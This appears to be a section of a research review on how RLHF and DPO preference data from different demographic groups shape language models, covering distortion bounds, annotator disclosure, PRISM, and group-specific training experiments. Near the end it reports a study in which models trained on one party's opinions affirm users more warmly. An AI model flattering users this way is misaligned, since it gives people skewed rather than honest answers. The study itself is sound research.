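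They tested the idea on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, in which some annotators chose the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. The hidden context here is the criterion, not the annotator's group. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply, a reward model trained on the helpfulness judgements preferred the harmful reply 52.4% of the time. The figure was 3.7% for a model trained on the harmlessness judgements and 25.1% for one trained on both. Pooling the judgements produced a compromise that served neither criterion fully, much as the theory predicts, but the experiment does not show that the same happens with demographic groups.

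### Distortion

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, quantify how much benefit a method can lose. They assume that each user assigns every answer a utility between 0 and 1 and chooses between answers according to a personal Bradley-Terry model. A parameter, written k here to distinguish it from the penalty weight, sets how reliably choices follow utilities. At k = 4.6, a user would pick a worthless answer over a perfect one about 1% of the time. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves with unlimited data. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, users could have had twice the average utility.

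If each user provides one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}},$$

which is about 2.34 at k = 4.6. The proof uses a small minority with a lot at stake. Suppose 5% of users give one answer a utility of 1 and all others 0, while the remaining 95% give that answer 0 and each of the others 0.022. The minority almost always picks its favourite, the majority chooses nearly at random, and every pair of answers comes out at about 50–50. The minority's favourite has more than twice the average utility of any other answer, but nothing in the comparisons reveals it.

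RLHF's distortion can exceed this minimum. Without a limit on how far the model may move from its starting point, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of the expression above, or about 5.5 at k = 4.6. With such a limit, the worst-case distortion grows exponentially with k. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis. Nash learning from human feedback, which trains on win rates directly instead of fitting a reward, achieves the minimum.

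In the exponential case, training can push the model towards an answer that almost nobody wants. Gölz and colleagues give an example with three answers. Most users love the first and slightly like the second, while a tiny minority likes only the third. Annotators mostly compare the second and third answers with the first. The minority's firm preference for the third gives it a slightly better record in these comparisons than the second, and so a higher reward. The starting model almost never gives the first answer, and the limit on how far training can move the model keeps that answer rare. Training therefore mainly shifts the model from the second answer towards the third, which has the higher reward.

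This case requires a large mismatch between the answers annotators compare and those the starting model gives. In the standard recipe the SFT model writes the answers being compared, so the mismatch should be smaller, but it may be considerable when developers reuse a public dataset of other models' answers. Gölz and colleagues left open how bad RLHF can be when there is no mismatch. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, has since analysed the mismatch more finely for a version of RLHF that caps the rewards. Its subtitle gives a much more favourable verdict, describing RLHF as "a decent utilitarian aligner", and Haghtalab is an author of both papers.

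Even a low distortion would not show that a model treats groups equally. A model that gave 95% of users a perfect answer and 5% a worthless one would have a distortion of no more than 1.06. Gölz and colleagues acknowledge that high average utility is necessary but not sufficient for a varied population. Brodkey and colleagues therefore calculate distortion separately for each group, comparing what the group gets with what it would get from the best fixed mixture of answers for that group.

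### Why a dialect gap needs another explanation

These results all concern people who want different answers to the same prompt. They give good reason to expect gaps in opinion, tone, level of detail and choice of topic, but they do not by themselves predict that a model will be less accurate for speakers of a dialect. Someone who asks in AAL for the boiling point of ethanol wants the same number as someone who asks in standard English. If annotators from both groups recognise the right number, pooling their judgements rewards the model for giving it.

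A gap in accuracy between dialects depends instead on how training on some prompts affects responses to others. Gölz and colleagues deliberately leave this effect out by analysing one prompt at a time. Preference fine-tuning can also change an existing gap even when annotators agree, as the earlier example of two groups with different starting points showed.

Dialect is also partly visible to the reward model, which receives the prompt and so can learn to score answers to AAL prompts differently from answers to standard English ones. Whether this helps AAL speakers depends on who judged the answers. If the annotators did not speak AAL, the reward would reflect what outsiders think is a good answer to an AAL speaker. A better voting rule could not fix this, because the data would not include AAL speakers' preferences.

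### Outvoted and under-sampled groups

A reward model can also serve a group badly because it has too little data about that group, even if the group's members agree with everyone else. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, use an earlier result for rewards that are linear in known features of the prompt and answer. If developers fit a group's reward only to its own judgements, the bound on the error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of judgements, so having a quarter of the data about doubles the bound.

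Suppose that speakers of a dialect and of the standard language both pick the better of two answers 70% of the time, and that the reward model learns about each variety separately. A majority for the worse answer is practically impossible with 500 judgements in the standard language, but happens 16% of the time with five in the dialect. Strong optimisation magnifies this sampling error just as it magnifies a majority. If three of the five judgements favoured the worse answer, a model that started at 50/50 with β = 0.1 would give dialect speakers the better answer only about 2% of the time.

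Mukherjee and colleagues show this effect in an experiment with film reviews, in which a simulated majority wanted positive text and a minority wanted concise text. Their training method fits a separate reward for each group and then favours the group with the lowest reward, which keeps the majority's preferences from simply overriding the minority's. The minority's results still got worse as its share of the data fell from 20% towards 1%. Small group size also weakens guarantees for fairer reward models. In *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) prove a limit on how unequal their reward model can be across groups, but the limit includes an error term that depends on the size of the smallest group. That term shrinks with more data from that group but not with more computing.

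More data does not help a group that others outvote. In the two-group example, collecting a hundred times as many judgements in the same proportions would leave the pooled rate at 58%, whereas for an under-sampled group it would cut the error to about a tenth. Pooling causes a group to be outvoted, but it can help an under-sampled group that shares the majority's tastes, because the reward model can then learn from everyone's judgements. Mukherjee and colleagues find that when groups have preference traits in common, the error can depend on the size of the whole dataset instead of the group's part of it. Many real groups probably have both problems, agreeing with the majority about facts but disagreeing about tone or politics.

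Poor results for a group do not show which problem it has. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, simulated 60 annotators who preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. A single reward model agreed with one group's choices 56.2% of the time and with the other two groups' choices 41.2% and 40.3% of the time. The researchers attribute this to a dominant majority, but each group had 20 members, so the simulation cannot show that a reward model favours larger groups. It is also weak evidence that one reward fits conflicting tastes poorly, because it used only 971 comparisons and the model's overall accuracy was 46.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing. A better test would vary a group's share of the judgements while keeping its number of judgements fixed, and then do the reverse.

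## Who judges the answers and how far groups disagree

When developers pool everyone's judgements, how much a group loses depends on its share of those judgements and on how far its members' choices differ from other people's. Developers published some figures on annotators' backgrounds up to 2022 and very few since. Researchers have built datasets that record who made each judgement. In these datasets, demographic groups differ on average, but individuals within a group differ far more, and some people contradict their own earlier ratings.

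### What developers have disclosed

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI's researchers wrote that on tasks where people might disagree, the labellers should include members of the groups that the model will affect. The 21 labellers who answered their survey had a range of nationalities and ethnicities but were more likely to be White and American.

Of the 19 InstructGPT labellers who answered a voluntary survey by Ouyang and colleagues, ten identified as Southeast Asian and six as White, and about three-quarters were under 35. Roughly half the team did not answer, so these figures are imprecise. Still, they are no evidence that White Americans made most of the choices behind InstructGPT.

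The labellers' backgrounds may have mattered less than how OpenAI selected them. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers that the researchers had also judged, and the researchers set a soft cut-off at 75% agreement with their own judgements. For legal reasons the researchers could not hire by demographic group, so they asked candidates for which cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive speech. The labellers they hired still agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Some used a translation service to judge simple requests in languages they did not speak, which would have made it hard to tell whether an answer sounded natural.

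Other early projects each recruited raters from a single country. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, reports that the workers who produced Anthropic's 2022 data on helpfulness and harmlessness all lived in the United States and that 68% were White. Anthropic did not screen them for agreement with its researchers. DeepMind's raters for *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) all lived in the United Kingdom and spoke English as their first language, and 81% were White.

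Even a complete count of the workers in each demographic group would not give each group's share of the judgements, because some workers contribute far more than others. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Anthropic paid 324 people in the United States to provoke harmful answers from its models, and about 50 of them wrote roughly 80% of the attacks. Only 115 filled in the demographic survey, and because it was anonymous, the researchers could not link anyone's background to their work.

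The companies have disclosed less since then. Chalkidis reviewed the public documentation of six model families, up to GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI's documents after InstructGPT contain nothing further on how it chooses annotators. Anthropic says in its documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4 that several "data work platforms" manage the workers who select preferred outputs, but does not say who those workers are. Google says in its report on the first Gemini that it considered gender, age and ethnicity for "certain" data work, but does not make clear whether this included preference judgements. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate any group's share of the judgements for these models, or tell whether the annotators are more or less varied than in 2022.

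AI feedback has also moved part of the judging from annotators to whoever writes the principles. Chalkidis notes that Claude's earlier constitution drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and encouraged the model to consider non-Western perspectives. For Claude 3, Anthropic added a principle on respect for disability rights. Chalkidis thinks the principle most likely came from Collective Constitutional AI, a project in which members of the public supplied the principles.

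A model that judges answers against written principles still has to interpret them. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that the designers' preferences enter through the wording of the principles, while the model's understanding of that wording comes from its pretraining text. Outsiders can read a published constitution, but they cannot tell from it how the model applies the principles to a dialect speaker's request.

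### Who chooses the model and who benefits

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) links every rating to a profile of the person who gave it, information that the companies leave out. In late 2023 the team recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through the crowdwork site Prolific. The participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models.

Each participant first answered a survey about their background and how they wanted a model to behave. Kirk and colleagues then asked them to hold six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to their values and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four models answered the opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers recorded as a score from 1 to 100, and continued with the highest-rated model.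 Unlike OpenAI with InstructGPT, the researchers gave no guidelines on what makes an answer good. They told the models to keep to 50 words so that length would not sway the ratings.

The British and American samples roughly matched each country's census on age, ethnicity and gender. Elsewhere, Kirk and colleagues ran 33 national studies, with quotas that gave each world region similar numbers of participants. The full sample still leans White, Western and educated, and everyone in it wrote in English, so PRISM cannot show what people want from a chatbot in Bengali or Swahili. Large international samples can also be lopsided within countries. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces a dataset, Community Alignment, in which 69% of the Indian annotators are men. In a subset balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, the figure is 54%.

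PRISM's participants mostly agreed that answers should be factual, fluent and helpful, giving these qualities average importance scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. They disagreed much more about whether a model should reflect their own values, which had an average score of 54 and a standard deviation of 26. This supports the expectation that pooling judgements will cause more problems for opinions and tone than for facts.

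The ranking of the models depended on who rated them. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans, a small Llama model seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B seven places higher in Africa. Some of this is probably chance, because even random samples of 100 people often disagreed about which of the top ten models was best. People also asked about different things, but differences remained when they asked the same thing, as when seven religious and seven non-religious participants all asked whether God exists.

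Kirk and colleagues then tested how the choice of judges affects everyone else:

1. They drew a panel of participants at random, either from the whole national sample (10, 20, 50 or 100 people) or from one group only (100 men, 100 White people or 100 people aged 45 and over).
2. The panel "chose" the model with the highest average rating among its members.
3. The researchers calculated how well that model suited the whole sample, and how well it suited people outside the favoured group.
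4. They repeated this over many draws and compared the distributions of results.

In the American sample, small panels were more likely than large ones to choose a poor model. Panels of men chose worse models for the population than mixed panels of the same size. Panels of White people chose better models for the population as a whole than representative panels did, but worse ones for non-White people. This is probably because White participants were the majority, so a White panel estimated the majority's preferences with less noise. A developer who looked only at average satisfaction would have preferred the White panel despite the worse result for non-White people.

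Even the most popular model in the American sample was the top choice only 45% of the time when it appeared alongside three others, compared with the 25% expected by chance. The panels chose between finished models, so the experiment does not show what training on their judgements would do. Researchers have since tested reward models on PRISM, and others have trained models on separate groups' ratings, in one case using ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany.

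### Learning from one group's judgements

In *Whose Preferences?*, Agis Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) trained small content moderation classifiers, rather than chatbots, on different groups' judgements. They showed 1,000 crowdworkers pairs of often toxic comments that were similar except for the group they mentioned, such as two religions. Each worker decided for 20 pairs whether it would be unfair to delete one comment and keep the other, and then guessed how the average American would answer. The researchers had picked the 1,500 pairs that caused the most disagreement in an earlier study, so typical comments would probably divide people less.

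Workers' own opinions differed by age, politics and education. The odds of accepting different treatment for the two comments were 0.79 times as high for workers with only a high-school education as for graduates. If 30% of graduates accepted it, about 25% of the high-school group would. Gender made no significant difference. Race and LGBTQ+ identity made a significant difference only to workers' guesses about the average American's views, although the paper's abstract lists both among the gaps in "fairness preferences". Annotators are also guessing at other people's views, rather than giving their own preferences, whenever instructions ask what most people would find offensive.

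The classifiers learned from the guesses too, because the researchers needed older data for training and most of it contained only guesses. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of a classifier's accuracy on each of the two possible answers, so random guessing scores 50%.

| Training data from | Accuracy on non-White annotators | Accuracy on White annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Non-White annotators | 55.6% | 58.1% |
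| White annotators | 58.4% | 66.5% |
| All annotators | 57.4% | 64.5% |

The classifier trained on White annotators predicted non-White annotators slightly better than their own classifier did. If the two groups simply held different views, each classifier should have done best on its own group. The result looks more like a shortage of data, or more disagreement within the non-White group, than like a minority being outvoted. Agis Lerner and colleagues mention both possibilities but did not separate them.

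They also combined the classifiers for different groups by vote, with equal weight for each. In 9 of 24 combinations of gender, race, age and politics, the vote did better than the single classifier trained on all annotators, and it did significantly worse in none. But accuracy rose by 4.0 points for non-White annotators and 5.4 for White ones, so the racial gap went from 6.5 points to 7.9, a change small enough to be due to chance. Combining several classifiers often improves accuracy whatever they were trained on, so the gains may not all come from equal weighting.

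### Groups, individuals and noise

The POPQUORN dataset (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) gives a sense of how large group differences are. Its annotators, recruited to resemble the American population, used five-point scales to rate how offensive Reddit comments were and how polite workplace emails were. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) compared each group's average rating with the overall average. Black annotators rated the comments about a fifth of a point more offensive than average, and White annotators rated them slightly less offensive. Men and women gave almost identical ratings. Black annotators rated the emails about a tenth of a point more polite than average, and Asian annotators rated them about a tenth less polite.

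Such differences are a poor guide to any one person's judgments. Hu and Collier estimate that persona variables, such as demographics, account for less than 10% of the variance in annotations (cited in Brown, Atreja and colleagues, *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, 2025). According to Occhipinti and colleagues, Orlikowski and colleagues similarly found in *Beyond Demographics* (2025) that a person's past annotations predict their ratings better than demographic labels do.

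Even so, a group difference that barely predicts individual choices can have a large effect on a model, because individual quirks tend to cancel out over thousands of judgements and a consistent group difference doesn't. Suppose there are two equally large groups, and 55% of the first and 45% of the second prefer answer 1 to answer 2. Knowing a person's group then explains only 1% of the variance in individual choices. But a reward model trained only on the first group's judgements would score answer 1 higher than answer 2 by 0.2, and one trained only on the second group's would score it lower by 0.2. If the language model initially chose each answer half the time and β were 0.1, it would give answer 1 in 88% of cases after training on the first group's judgements, and in 12% after training on the second group's.

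Some of the remaining variation comes from individuals rating inconsistently, rather than from stable differences between them. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for cases where one person had rated nearly the same thing twice. In PRISM they found 683 such pairs, and in 20% of them the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

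In the PluriHarms dataset, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot would be. When two requests asked for the same thing in different words, 17% of annotators' ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version.

Ghafouri and colleagues claim that removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on repeated ratings. They simulated panels of five annotators. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels from the more consistent half reversed the verdict on 17 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half reversed it on 11. They do not explain how these counts produce 18.6%. The claim also needs a comparison with removing a random half of the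 annotators, which would reverse some close votes too.

Their measure of inconsistency is also debatable. For each annotator, they divided the variance of the ratings within a theme, such as privacy, by the variance expected from a random set of the same person's ratings. Prompts within a theme vary in how dangerous they are, so someone who separates mild requests from serious ones may count as inconsistent. The more "inconsistent" half of annotators also rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average. Filtering them out would therefore also raise the average harm rating, and a model trained on the remaining data might refuse more requests.

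Ethnicity, gender, age, education and politics were poor predictors of who was inconsistent, although the analysis included 97 annotators and could have missed small effects. If noise is spread evenly, it blurs every group's preferences without favouring any. Screening annotators for agreement with the majority is riskier because it can exclude careful annotators with minority views along with careless ones. Asking people to rate a few items twice avoids this problem because it compares each person only with themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that this would add 5–10% to the cost.

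### Whose judgements AI annotators resemble

A model that replaces human annotators might match one group's judgments more consistently than a mixed team would. Brown and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash on four sets of texts that people had rated for toxicity, offensiveness or politeness. They compared about 75,000 model labels with those of individual annotators.

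No group's ratings consistently agreed most with the models'. The models' ratings agreed more with those of White annotators on offensiveness and politeness in POPQUORN, but more with those of non-White annotators on one of the toxicity datasets. Brown and colleagues estimate that a model was at most about 5% more likely to agree with one group than with another. The amount of disagreement among human annotators about a text predicted the models' agreement with them far better than the annotators' demographics did. The researchers conclude that under-representing particular groups is not a substantial concern when models do the labelling.

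Occhipinti and colleagues reached a less reassuring conclusion with 23 open-weight models. They compared the full distribution of each group's ratings with the probabilities that a model gave to the five possible answers. Every tuned model matched White annotators more closely than Black or Asian ones, and college-educated annotators more closely than those with less education. The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because both found closer agreement with White annotators on the POPQUORN data. Brown and colleagues' overall results were mixed because they included other datasets. They also merged all non-White annotators into one group, which could hide a difference between Black and Asian annotators.

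Occhipinti and colleagues tested base and tuned versions of most models. They scored how closely each model's ratings matched those of different groups, with 1 meaning a perfect match. The average gap between the scores for White and Black annotators was 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for tuned ones. This suggests that post-training made the models match the two groups more evenly, but the size of the change is uncertain because the gaps shrank when the researchers equalised the number of annotators per text. The comparison also doesn't separate the effects of SFT and preference fine-tuning.

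Telling a model to answer as a member of a missing group did not make up for that group's absence. When Occhipinti and colleagues told instruction-tuned models to rate texts as a Black annotator would, the ratings moved further from those of real Black annotators. The instruction raised the models' offensiveness ratings by an amount about 50% larger than the real difference between Black annotators' ratings and the average. The same kind of instruction brought base models closer to every group, so the researchers suspect that instruction tuning taught the models to exaggerate differences between groups.

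All of these tests used comments, emails and tweets. A model that rates Reddit comments much like White annotators do may not prefer the same chatbot answers as them.

### What annotators are for

Whether an unrepresentative set of annotators is a fault depends on what the annotators are supposed to contribute. Coyne distinguishes three roles. Annotators may extend the designers' own judgement to cases that the designers have no time to consider. They may provide evidence, either about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority, like a small legislature whose decisions count because of whom its members represent. Each role calls for different people and a different response to disagreement:

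| Role | Whom to recruit | What disagreement means |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | People who judge as the designers would | Error |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Mostly error |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know those views well | Part of what the designers want to learn |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | A dispute to settle by a fair rule |

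Coyne places InstructGPT in the first row because OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences and selected labellers accordingly. Anthropic's 2022 project fits the evidence role better because it let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. Projects often mix the roles in ways that defeat their purpose. For example, recruiting a varied team to learn about different kinds of harm achieves little if the developer then removes the people who disagree with its staff. Coyne also warns that a company could present its annotators as independent experts or representatives while keeping control of the result, which would make it appear to share responsibility that it still holds.

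Coyne recommends collecting judgements separately for each quality and choosing the annotators' role to suit it. Designers could decide a chatbot's tone themselves, people with medical knowledge could check drug doses, and a representative panel could decide how the chatbot handles political controversy. This would cost more than collecting a single set of comparisons. It also leaves open how much each quality should count in the final reward, and Coyne acknowledges that this again raises the question of who should decide.

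How the offensiveness ratings in POPQUORN should be used depends on the annotators' role. If annotators are meant to extend the designers' judgement, the higher ratings from Black annotators matter only if the designers agree with them. If the ratings are evidence of average American opinion, Black annotators should count in proportion to their share of the population, and a difference of a fifth of a point would barely change the average. If offensiveness is partly a question of who gets hurt, the people a comment targets may know more about it than others do, and their ratings deserve extra weight. Ouyang and colleagues suggested something similar in 2022 for text that disproportionately affects a minority group.

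## Experiments that train models on one group's preferences

Surveys show that groups rate answers differently, but testing whether those differences affect a model requires a training experiment. In the simplest design, researchers train each copy of a model on a different group's judgements and keep everything else the same. A few teams have done this with real people's feedback. Others have simulated the annotators, which lets them set the size of a bias and measure how much of it the model learns.

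### What real annotators rated differently

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trained models on ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, recruited through Prolific. Each person rated five answers on five qualities, which gave 27,375 ratings. All the prompts were about gender, and many were hostile. The answers came from a model without safety training, which the researchers sometimes told to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person. German participants saw machine translations.

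Seven differences between groups were statistically significant:

| Groups compared | Quality rated | Odds ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | Toxicity | 0.82 | 0.002 |
| Men and women | Stereotypical bias | 0.79 | <0.001 |
| Conservatives and liberals | Emotional awareness | 1.27 | 0.01 |
| Conservatives and liberals | Sensitivity | 1.28 | 0.006 |
| Black and White people | Emotional awareness | 1.44 | 0.001 |
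| Black and White people | Sensitivity | 1.58 | <0.001 |
| Ages 51–60 and 18–30 | Helpfulness | 0.59 | <0.001 |

An odds ratio below 1 means the first group tended to give lower ratings. Ali and colleagues describe the first result as men rating answers 18% less toxic, but the 18% is a reduction in the odds. If 40% of women agreed that an answer was toxic, about 35% of men would. If 40% of White participants found an answer emotionally aware, about 49% of Black participants would.

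None of the ratings differed significantly by country. Toxicity ratings did not differ significantly by politics or ethnicity, and emotional awareness ratings did not differ significantly by gender. With 70 comparisons, one or two of the seven significant differences could easily be false positives. The weakest of the seven is the political difference in emotional awareness ratings, which the researchers later used in training.

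### Training on each group's ratings

Ali and colleagues then used DPO to train separate models on toxicity ratings from women or men, and on emotional awareness ratings from liberals or conservatives and from White or Black participants. They used the same number of ratings from both groups in each comparison and repeated the training on seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They used GPT-4o mini to score the resulting answers for toxicity from 0 to 1 and to mark each answer as emotionally aware or not.

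| Feedback compared | Score | Difference | Approximate 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women minus men | Toxicity | −0.035 | −0.057 to −0.013 | 0.002 |
| Liberals minus conservatives | Emotional awareness | +0.049 | +0.012 to +0.086 | 0.010 |
| White minus Black people | Emotional awareness | +0.046 | +0.019 to +0.073 | 0.001 |

The intervals here are calculated from the p-values, assuming normally distributed estimates. A difference of 0.049 means about five more answers in every hundred counted as emotionally aware. These effects are modest compared with that of the training itself. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings cut the toxicity score by 0.242, about seven times the difference between the models trained on women's and men's ratings. How the researchers combined conflicting ratings also mattered more than whose ratings they used.

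Models trained on different groups' ratings of one quality did not differ significantly in the other. Models trained on women's toxicity ratings did not differ significantly in emotional awareness from those trained on men's (p = 0.86). Models trained on emotional awareness ratings did not differ significantly in toxicity, whether the raters were grouped by politics (p = 0.50) or by ethnicity (p = 0.88).

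These null results help to rule out the possibility that the main effects arose simply because conservatives' ratings were noisier than liberals' and so produced a weaker version of the same training. Training on everyone's emotional awareness ratings raised emotional awareness by 0.083 and lowered toxicity by about 0.146. If the two effects scale together, a group difference of 0.049 in emotional awareness should come with a difference of nearly 0.09 in toxicity. The experiment could detect a toxicity difference of 0.035, so it would probably have detected one that large. The test for carry-over from toxicity to emotional awareness is much less informative, because the expected effect is only about 0.01.

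The choice of group made no consistent difference to general knowledge either. Ali and colleagues gave every model 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects. Averaged over the seven models, accuracy was 0.8 percentage points higher with women's feedback than with men's, 0.1 points higher with conservatives' than with liberals', and 0.2 points higher with Black participants' than with White participants'. These differences don't suggest a real effect, because sampling error on a single score can exceed 1.5 points and three of the models scored near chance or not far above it.

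It is less certain that the groups themselves caused the main differences. The sample included 138 Black participants, who gave about 690 ratings of emotional awareness, and the White training set had to be equally small. All seven models learned from the same ratings. If those 690 happened to be unusual, every model would be affected, so their agreement does not show that another sample of Black and White annotators would give the same result. The researchers could have checked this by randomly splitting one group, training on each half and measuring how much the models differed.

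The difference in average survey ratings does not by itself explain the training results, because DPO learns from which of two answers people rated higher. If Black participants had scored every answer higher for emotional awareness by the same amount, the order of the answers would not change and DPO would learn nothing from the higher scores. Either the groups also ranked some answers differently or the difference in training results came from chance, and average ratings cannot show which.

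The scoring is a bigger problem for any conclusion about fairness, because GPT-4o mini scored how emotionally aware the answers were. Ali and colleagues checked its scores against those of two human experts on 50 answers and found 85% agreement, but they did not ask Black or conservative participants to score the models trained on those groups' feedback. Occhipinti and colleagues found that tuned models' ratings of offensiveness and politeness resemble White annotators' ratings more than Black annotators'. If GPT-4o mini's scores for emotional awareness lean the same way, a model that learned Black participants' preferences well would score lower as a result.

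### Opinions and neutral topics

With survey questions, researchers can compare a trained model's answers with those of the group itself. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, did this for 13 American groups defined by politics, gender, education, income or marital status. Their preferences came from real people, who had answered questions for the Pew Research Center, but the text came from a language model:

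1. A model turned each survey question into a casual message to a chatbot and wrote replies arguing for each possible answer.
2. For each group, the researchers labelled a reply "preferred" if it argued for the answer that the group's members gave most often, and "rejected" if it argued for another.
3. They trained a separate copy of each of four chat models on each group's pairs by DPO.
4. They tested the copies on 265 questions held back from training, counting how often a copy favoured its group's most common answer.

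Each copy learned its own group's opinions rather than popular opinions in general. On questions where groups disagreed, the chat models favoured a given group's most common answer 29.1% of the time before training. After DPO, a copy favoured its own group's most common answer 40.6% of the time and another group's 28.0% of the time. The Democratic and Republican copies learned from the same questions, often with the preferred and rejected replies swapped, so these results are good evidence that the source of the preferences caused the change.

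Zhao and colleagues also trained copies by SFT on the preferred replies alone. The copies' match with their own group rose to 37.7%, and their match with other groups rose to 30.3%. SFT can therefore also teach a model a group's opinions, but DPO separated the groups more sharply in this experiment.

Every group's match improved, but not equally. The Democratic copies gained 6.1 percentage points more than the Republican ones (95% interval 1.3 to 11.4), which roughly doubled an existing gap. The female copies gained 6.3 points more than the male ones (2.5 to 9.9) and overtook them. The never-married copies gained 3.6 points more than the married ones (0.1 to 6.7). Differences by education and income were too uncertain to interpret. One group's preferences could not override another's, because each group had its own copy and the groups being compared had equal amounts of training data. Some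 groups' opinions were easier to learn for another reason. Zhao and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that Republican opinions were further from what the chat models already favoured.

A group's opinions also affected answers to people who had not mentioned politics. The researchers gave the copies posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. The Democratic copies' replies scored 0.26 to 0.34 points higher than the Republican copies' on a five-point scale of how warmly a reply affirmed the writer. The posts with the largest differences usually resembled survey questions on which the two parties had taken opposite sides. The difference may therefore reflect opinions on subjects such as family obligations rather than a general habit of agreeing with people. The researchers trained each copy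 only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary between training runs.

These copies learned from openly opinionated replies. A model picking up annotators' opinions from their ratings of everyday conversations would be more surprising. One small experiment tested whether this happens, using real ratings from PRISM and only conversations in which participants could talk about anything. The experimenters trained four copies of a half-billion-parameter model, each on about 600 preference pairs from one country: the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile or Mexico. They then compared the copies' answers to international survey questions with real answers from each country.

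No copy was reliably closer to the opinions of its own country. The American and British copies had a small own-country advantage of about 0.02 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1, while the Chilean and Mexican copies had disadvantages of 0.03 and 0.02. All four confidence intervals included zero. All four copies resembled American and British opinion most, so this pattern would be expected even if the training had no effect on opinions. The American and British copies differed slightly in style. The American one used more colons and the British one more question marks, but a classifier could tell their answers apart only 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With so few pairs and such a small model, the experiment could have missed a weak transfer of opinions.

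### Planted biases and simulated people

In the experiments with real annotators, nobody knows exactly how biased the judgements were. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) instead simulates 60 annotators with chosen biases. The experiment tests a correction to DPO, but its first step shows what ordinary DPO does with a known bias.

In one experiment, researchers took pairs of answers from a public dataset and signed each answer with a first name associated with women or men and with Black or White people. Simulated annotators judged the answers on quality but also favoured women's names and, on average, names associated with Black people. The average bias was about 1 on the log-odds scale, so a typical annotator choosing between two equally good answers would pick the one with the favoured name about 73% of the time. Before direct preference optimization (DPO), the models used each type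 of name about equally often.

| Model | Women's names, before → after DPO | Names associated with Black people, before → after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 49.8% → 96.4% | 51.7% → 99.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.5% → 96.7% | 52.1% → 98.6% |

The results varied little over three training runs. Amplification was especially strong for the race-associated names, because 20 of the 60 annotators leaned the other way. When two answers differed only in the race associated with the names, the annotators' combined votes favoured the names associated with Black people by about two to one. After DPO, the smaller model favoured them by 110 to one. The preference of a third of the annotators almost disappeared from the model's answers, much like the preference collapse that Xiao and colleagues predicted.

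Real annotators' biases can have smaller effects. Ferrara and colleagues also trained models on judgements from 227 real people, who had about equally strong preferences for longer answers and for formatting such as headings and bullet points. DPO made the smaller model's answers a third longer, from 289 to 385 tokens on average, but raised the share with formatting only from 58% to 62%, a change within the variation between runs. The model's implicit reward had still shifted somewhat towards formatting, so an audit of the answers alone could miss a learned bias.

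The experiment with names shows that DPO can turn a moderate shared bias into a nearly absolute one, but it doesn't measure how biased real annotators are about names. Ferrara and colleagues knew of no public preference dataset that both identifies its annotators and has such names in the answers. The names also belonged to the supposed writer of the answer rather than to the user. A model that signs itself "Emily" too often is biased, but it may still treat users called Emily and Jamal identically.

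Berber and Oğuztüzün, in *Who Benefits from Alignment?*, asked more directly which people benefit from training, but they also used simulated people. They created 5,000 characters with ages, incomes, education and personalities based on American statistics. A language model played each character, reacted to ten everyday problems and, for each problem, wrote one response the character would prefer and one it would reject. The researchers trained a single copy of Llama 3 8B on all 50,000 pairs. Another copy of Llama 3 8B then scored from 0 to 1 how closely the model's answers before and after training matched each character's preferences.

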